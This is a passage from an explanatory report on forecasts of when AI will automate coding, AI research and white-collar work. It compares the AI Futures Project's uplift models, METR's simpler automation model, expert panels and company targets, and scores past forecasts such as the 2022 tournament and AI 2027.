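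The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder. At that point, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do the coding and matches the best people in "research taste", meaning choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company with one would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do all white-collar work.

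Once AI runs the research, progress keeps accelerating only if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some simulations, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

The hardest part of forecasting an Automated Coder is deciding how capable it has to be. The AI Futures Project at first measured this by METR's time horizon. In the spring, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August the forecasters doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough. The Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

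The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is *U* now and must reach *U\**, the number of doublings needed is

log₂ [(*U\** − 1) / (*U* − 1)].

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which is log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings. These would take 21 months and end in spring 2028.

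The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, from the less favourable result in METR's follow-up trial with developers. Starting there would push the date to spring 2030. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the Project derived from those surveys, the date would be early 2027.

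The Project's third method extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index. Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, but he had guessed the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the update, the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

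The ranges are very wide. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave mid-2032 as the median date for the Automated Coder, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. In April 2026 Lifland's median moved to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's to mid-2028. In August their colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures of 70% and nearly 90% to allow for unknown problems.

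### The jump to 2027

In November the Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

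The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for about 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November at less than 4%. The forecasters then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure and added several simpler methods.

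| Method | Median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the productivity gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |

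Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. Filtering the simulations also gives heavy weight to one estimate, and 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out that the 1.7 has much less public evidence behind it than the 1.9. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. By the same arithmetic, AI's contribution would then be about 1.2. The Project assumed that figure for May in one of its calculations, so there would have been little reason to change the model.

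The forecasters also had to guess how good AI's research taste already is. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, but only on tasks whose answers can be verified. AI did much worse on METR's task of designing new evaluations, which is harder to check.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Zvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many premises behind the most alarmed forecasts are still hotly contested. Even people who worry about an AI takeover usually think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

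### METR's simpler model

Kwa built a smaller model in February 2026, partly because the Project's model depended so heavily on one uncertain parameter: how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that parameter could move the Project's forecast for the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons.

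The main quantity is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It depends on effective compute *E*, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods:

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*E* / *E*₅₀)^*v*.

*E*₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. Kwa assumes that AI's share of the work never delays people, so by Amdahl's law researchers work 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, or 100 times as fast at 99% automation.

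A simplified calculation with Kwa's middle values has AI able to do 99% of the tasks in autumn 2031, close to the full simulation's median of 2032. If AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, reaching 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. Methods were improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, a two-million-fold increase takes 5.7 years. In the full simulation, slower growth in computing power after 2029 and harder-to-find ideas delay the date, while help from AI brings it forward.

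The forecast date depends most on the speed of automation. The same shortcut gives early 2029 at the fast end of Kwa's range for *v* and spring 2034 at the slow end. The date also depends on the starting point. If Anthropic staff were right in October that AI made them 12 times as productive, *f* was already about 92% and would reach 99% in spring 2029. Kwa's own July estimate of a 2.5-fold gain, which covers only coding help, gives early 2031.

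Kwa's model cautiously assumes that AI never automates all the research and that its research taste never produces an extra burst of progress. The model took only about 15 hours to build and write up, and Kwa doesn't put much weight on its exact dates. But Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

### Panels, markets and company targets

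Forecasters who don't build models of AI research usually give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

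The wording of the questions can mislead readers. An early LEAP question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later describe AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report of the answers, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

METR (2025) asked a small group of experts and expert forecasters how likely it would be that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold if tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median answer was 20.5% and the forecasters' was 18%. METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is already about twofold, without such a test result, so the same people might well answer differently now.

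Forecasts on prediction sites were closer to the Project's. In December 2025 the Project cited an aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. Forecasters on these sites can revise their answers at any time, but the questions define AGI in different ways.

AI companies have set the most ambitious dates, and two of them are not yet due. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). OpenAI counted agents that still needed human direction as a research "intern", so it could also declare this target met before AI can replace its researchers.

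Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses that term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but argues that it is unlikely to come true. AI companies can see unreleased models that outsiders can't, but they also gain from predicting dates that attract investors and staff.

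### Forecasts of a decade or more

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that useful agents were about a decade away. Asked on a podcast what the bottlenecks were, he answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the AI 2027 scenario, quotes the exchange in a post. The company had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the Project's forecasters expected.

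Forecasters who doubt how well agents will do in real-world use arrive at similar dates. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said that people were starting to see the enormous inertia of the real world, which would delay changes across society, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Murray and Karpathy spoke before the 2026 jump in capabilities. They argued that impressive results don't carry over easily to messy work. This can be true even if agents progress quickly on benchmarks, and their record on real requests partly supports it.

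Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, gives a forecast between the extremes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, with a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Reasons it could take longer include a shortage of computing power around 2028 and the possibility that AI can't learn continuously on the job. Alexander separately forecasts how long AI will then take to do even half of those jobs in practice, giving a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Adding the two medians gives a rough date of about 2044 for AI doing half of those jobs.

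### Scenarios without odds

Governments have mostly avoided single dates. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), written with experts, the OECD describes four classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and judges all four plausible. The UK's Government Office for Science describes five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), ranging from slower progress than expected to a take-off with large economic effects. It says they are tools for testing policies, not predictions.

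A planner can use such scenarios to check whether a policy would work in both a stall and a take-off. They don't show how much to spend on preparing for each, because an outcome described as plausible could have a 5% chance or a 60% chance. The OECD published its paper in February, and evidence from the rest of the year has made acceleration more likely and a stall before 2030 less likely, though a shortage of money or chips could still cause one.

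### Definitions or speed?

| Milestone | Definition | Forecaster | Date made | Median and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: month-long tasks | Half of checkable 167-hour tasks | Extension of METR's trend | Nov 2026 | Late summer 2027 to spring 2028 |
| Software: Automated Coder | A company would give up its software engineers before its AI | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Apr 2026 | Mid-2028 |
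| Software: Automated Coder | Same | Lifland, AI Futures Project | Apr 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Software: Automated Coder | Same | Halstead, AI Futures Project | Aug 2026 | 60% by Jan 2030, 80% by Jan 2035 |
| Computer use: day-long tasks | Half of 8-hour office jobs | Extension from OSWorld 2.0 at METR's rates | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2027 to summer 2028 |
| AI research: Superhuman AI Researcher | AI alone is better than the best human team without AI | Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | 2027; Feb 2027 to mid-2028 by method |
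| AI research: Superhuman AI Researcher | Same | Zvi | Nov 2026 | Under 50% by end of 2027 |
| AI research: automated researcher | Able to advance deep learning and alignment | OpenAI | Still current in Nov 2026 | Target of March 2028 |
| AI research: 99% automation | People do 1% of research tasks | Kwa, METR | Feb 2026 | 2032 |
| Remote work: Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
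| Remote work: 90% of jobs | Intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | 2034; middle half of the range 2027 to 2045 |
| Remote work: AGI | Varies by question | Metaculus and Manifold, cited by the AI Futures Project | Dec 2025 | 2030 |

The formulas of Kokotajlo and Kwa make it possible to separate definition from speed. In Kwa's model, uplift minus 1 equals *f*/(1 − *f*), which is the quantity that Kokotajlo extrapolates. Kokotajlo has it doubling every five months until uplift reaches 20. Kwa's middle values make it double about every nine months until uplift reaches 100. Starting both from an uplift of 2 in August 2026 gives these dates:

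| | Finish at 20-fold | Finish at 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5 months | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Doubling every 9 months | Late 2029 | Autumn 2031 |

Changing the threshold for the milestone moves the forecast date by 12 to 22 months, and changing the assumed speed of progress moves it by 18 to 28. Speed accounts for somewhat more of the disagreement in this comparison, which is imperfect because Kokotajlo's figures concern coding and Kwa's concern all of AI research.

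Definitions affect forecasts far more in broad surveys. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap comes more from how people respond to questions than from technology.

Lifland's forecasts are the clearest case of a change in expected speed. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 between August and November 2026, mostly because of METR's report, while the definition stayed the same. Zvi used the same definition and read the same report, but calls an arrival in 2027 less likely than not, while the Project calls it likely. Zvi's estimate is not far below 50%, so Zvi and the Project disagree less than their wording suggests.

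## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Forecasts of test scores one year ahead have mostly been close, but forecasts made in 2022 for three years ahead were much too low. Forecasts of how people would use agents have been wrong in both directions. AI companies' revenue grew faster than even enthusiasts expected, but agents took over whole jobs more slowly than the companies suggested. Many of the best-known forecasts are also hard to score, because the forecasters grade themselves or the measure changes before the forecast date.

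### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that have since happened.

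| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the overall speed of AI progress would get all four wrong, which is probably what happened. The participants weren't pessimistic about all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

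Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about rare events and slow-moving quantities. The median of the whole group's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the formula that extended the trend.

### A survey for 2025

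The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares their predictions with what happened.

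| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
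| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

During the survey, OpenAI's o3 raised the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score to 24%, which changed the starting point for the forecasts. The forecasters were least accurate on Cybench, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

The revenue error was larger. Part of it came from the survey's starting figure, which was out of date because the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

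A 2026 edition opened in January with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Nobody can score its forecasts until the year is over.

### METR's trend and a forecast withdrawn too soon

In its original study, in March 2025, METR forecast that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. That deadline falls in 2030, but the study's trend, in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 207 days, can already be checked. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, the best model would have reached about 8 hours by 20 November 2026. On that day Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, which the trend would have reached only in November 2027.

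The original study also found a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024 onwards, which gives a forecast of about 22 hours. This was better than the forecast based on a longer history, so the accuracy of an extended trend depends on where the trend starts.

METR's staff came closer with a one-year forecast. In an informal poll around the end of 2025, about a dozen of them gave an average chance of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. The November figure is between 16 and 32 hours.

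Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, made a similar forecast on 14 January 2026. Cotra's median for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend would take that to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra chose a higher figure because recent growth looked faster.

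Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra now guessed the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The November measurement is far closer to the January forecast than to the March one. Cotra seems to have revised the forecast too much because of one noisy result. But Cotra was predicting performance on METR's old tasks, which were nearly too easy to measure the strongest models, and METR measured the 27 hours on new ones. If the new tasks are harder for agents than old tasks of the same length, the best models might have scored well above 27 hours on the old set.

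Cotra had expected this problem. A one-hour repair is hard to split between people, but a month-long project usually breaks into parts that several people can do at once. The time one person takes may therefore be a poor measure of difficulty for longer tasks, and one of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring the time a large team would need instead.

The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* had expected in 2026 or 2027 had not appeared by November.

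### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. It included many numbers that readers could check. In February 2026 the project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means on schedule. For example, something that was predicted to take six months but took nine would have a pace of about 0.67.

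The forecasters estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaging across categories such as computing power and revenue. The mean across the 15 individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the forecasters preferred the 65% figure.

The table adds three of the scenario's figures for the end of 2026, which the forecasters haven't yet graded.

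| Prediction | Outcome | Who judged or measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | AI Futures Project |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October (OpenAI) | AI Futures Project |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $55 billion in 2026 | Above $65 billion (Anthropic) | Cloutier and colleagues |
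| 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by end of 2026 | About 4 hours in spring 2026, the latest measurement | METR |
| AI makes research on methods 1.9 times as fast by end of 2026 | Perhaps 2.3 times at Anthropic in October | Calculated from METR's estimate |

The scenario's 1.9 and METR's 1.9 in the last row measure different things. METR's figure covers all the improvement in Anthropic's models, and AI's own contribution to that is a factor of about 1.7. Nearly half of the earlier gains came from larger training runs, which haven't sped up, so methods would have had to improve about 2.3 times as fast to produce that 1.7. With METR's lowest plausible figure, the 2.3 falls to about 1.4, so the prediction may have come true early or may still be some way off.

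Zvi takes the optimistic reading of *AI 2027*'s accuracy and puts progress several months ahead of the scenario. METR's finding surprised people much closer to the subject than the tournament's participants. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Naam reaches the opposite verdict, calculating that the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks agents can do by a factor of more than 100. The calculation uses agents' 80% success rate on requests from AI companies' staff. The forecasters had based their task lengths on METR's tasks and warned that real work might be quite different, so Naam's figure reflects the gap between the benchmark and real work as much as an error in the scenario.

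Some of the scenario's predictions about ordinary use have held up better. It predicted that agents for personal errands would arrive in mid-2025 and struggle to find widespread use, as ChatGPT agent did. It also predicted that coding agents would behave "more like employees" and take instructions through office chat programs. The forecasters called this fairly accurate, though they hadn't seen much use through chat programs. The scenario overestimated the leading company's advantage, putting it three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the actual gap between the top American companies was nearer zero to two months.

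### Companies' own predictions

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Nobody set a test for either prediction. By September 2025 Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, so programmers had clearly started to work with agents. But in the British survey from the first half of 2025, fewer than 1% of firms had agents in regular use. Agents did join the workforce in software, but there is little sign that they materially changed the output of companies in other industries.

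OpenAI's next deadline was more specific. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman predicted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, though its definition covers only well-defined tasks done under human direction.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined the term, took the measurements and published the result, and that its evidence was mostly about spending. The success rates are less favorable to OpenAI's claim, since agents working alone still fail at most four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the definition includes some tasks that take a few days.

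The people who use the agents give the claim some support. In a survey OpenAI reported in November, its researchers said what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. People can overrate tools they like, but few teams would give up so many colleagues for something that didn't help. OpenAI has probably built what its definition describes, but someone who pictured an intern who takes a project away for three days and brings back a result would say the goal is still unmet.

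### Do errors on tests and errors on use point in opposite directions?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, except on revenue.

Revenue is a large exception. The 2025 survey's forecasters were more bullish than almost anyone and still predicted only about half the actual figure, and *AI 2027* was too low in both years. Forecasts that agents would take over whole jobs have been too bullish. Revenue can multiply while most firms delegate very little because it comes largely from a minority of heavy users, many of them programmers.

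Forecasts of test scores have not been consistently too high or too low either. Participants in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated scores, *AI 2027* overestimated them on software repair, and the 2025 survey overestimated them on one test and underestimated them on two. Whether forecasts were too high or too low depended mostly on who made them and when.

Accuracy in forecasting test scores is also weak evidence of who is right on the larger questions. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when AI will replace researchers, because they interpret the scores differently.

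### When the measure changes

The measure used to make a forecast has often changed by the time the forecast can be checked. METR changed its tasks twice in 2026, and in March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the mistake, an extra penalty term in the software that kept it from returning the curve that best matched the data. Anyone scoring a 2025 forecast has to decide which version of the measure to use.

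The choice of starting point affects a forecast's measured accuracy just as much. The AI Futures Project measured progress on SWE-bench Verified from a score of 72%. The forecast for mid-2025 was 85%, and the best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 of the 13 points predicted. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score when the scenario was published at about 64%. Measured from there, models had gained 10.5 of 21 points, or half the predicted rise.

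The forecasters also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because METR hadn't yet published its trial in which AI slowed developers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made its grade too harsh, since AI's help had grown during 2025 from a lower base.

The scenario's published graph of 80% time horizons contained an error. Progress in 2025 ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model behind it. Readers in tdo's discussion noticed that the graph put the horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. The best model at the end of the year reached 27 minutes, about a ninth of the graph's figure. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours the following spring, a few months later than the graph predicted, although METR had changed its tasks by then. Because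 the horizon grows so fast, a forecast that is a few months off can be wrong by a large factor on a given day.

Some forecasts cannot be checked because the measure they refer to is dropped. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to persuade from medium to high, but OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025.

Self-grading is a further weakness, though publishing the grades is better than not checking. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because a forecaster can score close to 100% by predicting only near-certainties. The tournament's participants gave probabilities, so the organisers could compare them with each other and with a simple formula.

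*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. In June 2026 an outside review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, graded eight of the essay's main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade, but they have stayed within months of the best closed ones. The scorecard also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.
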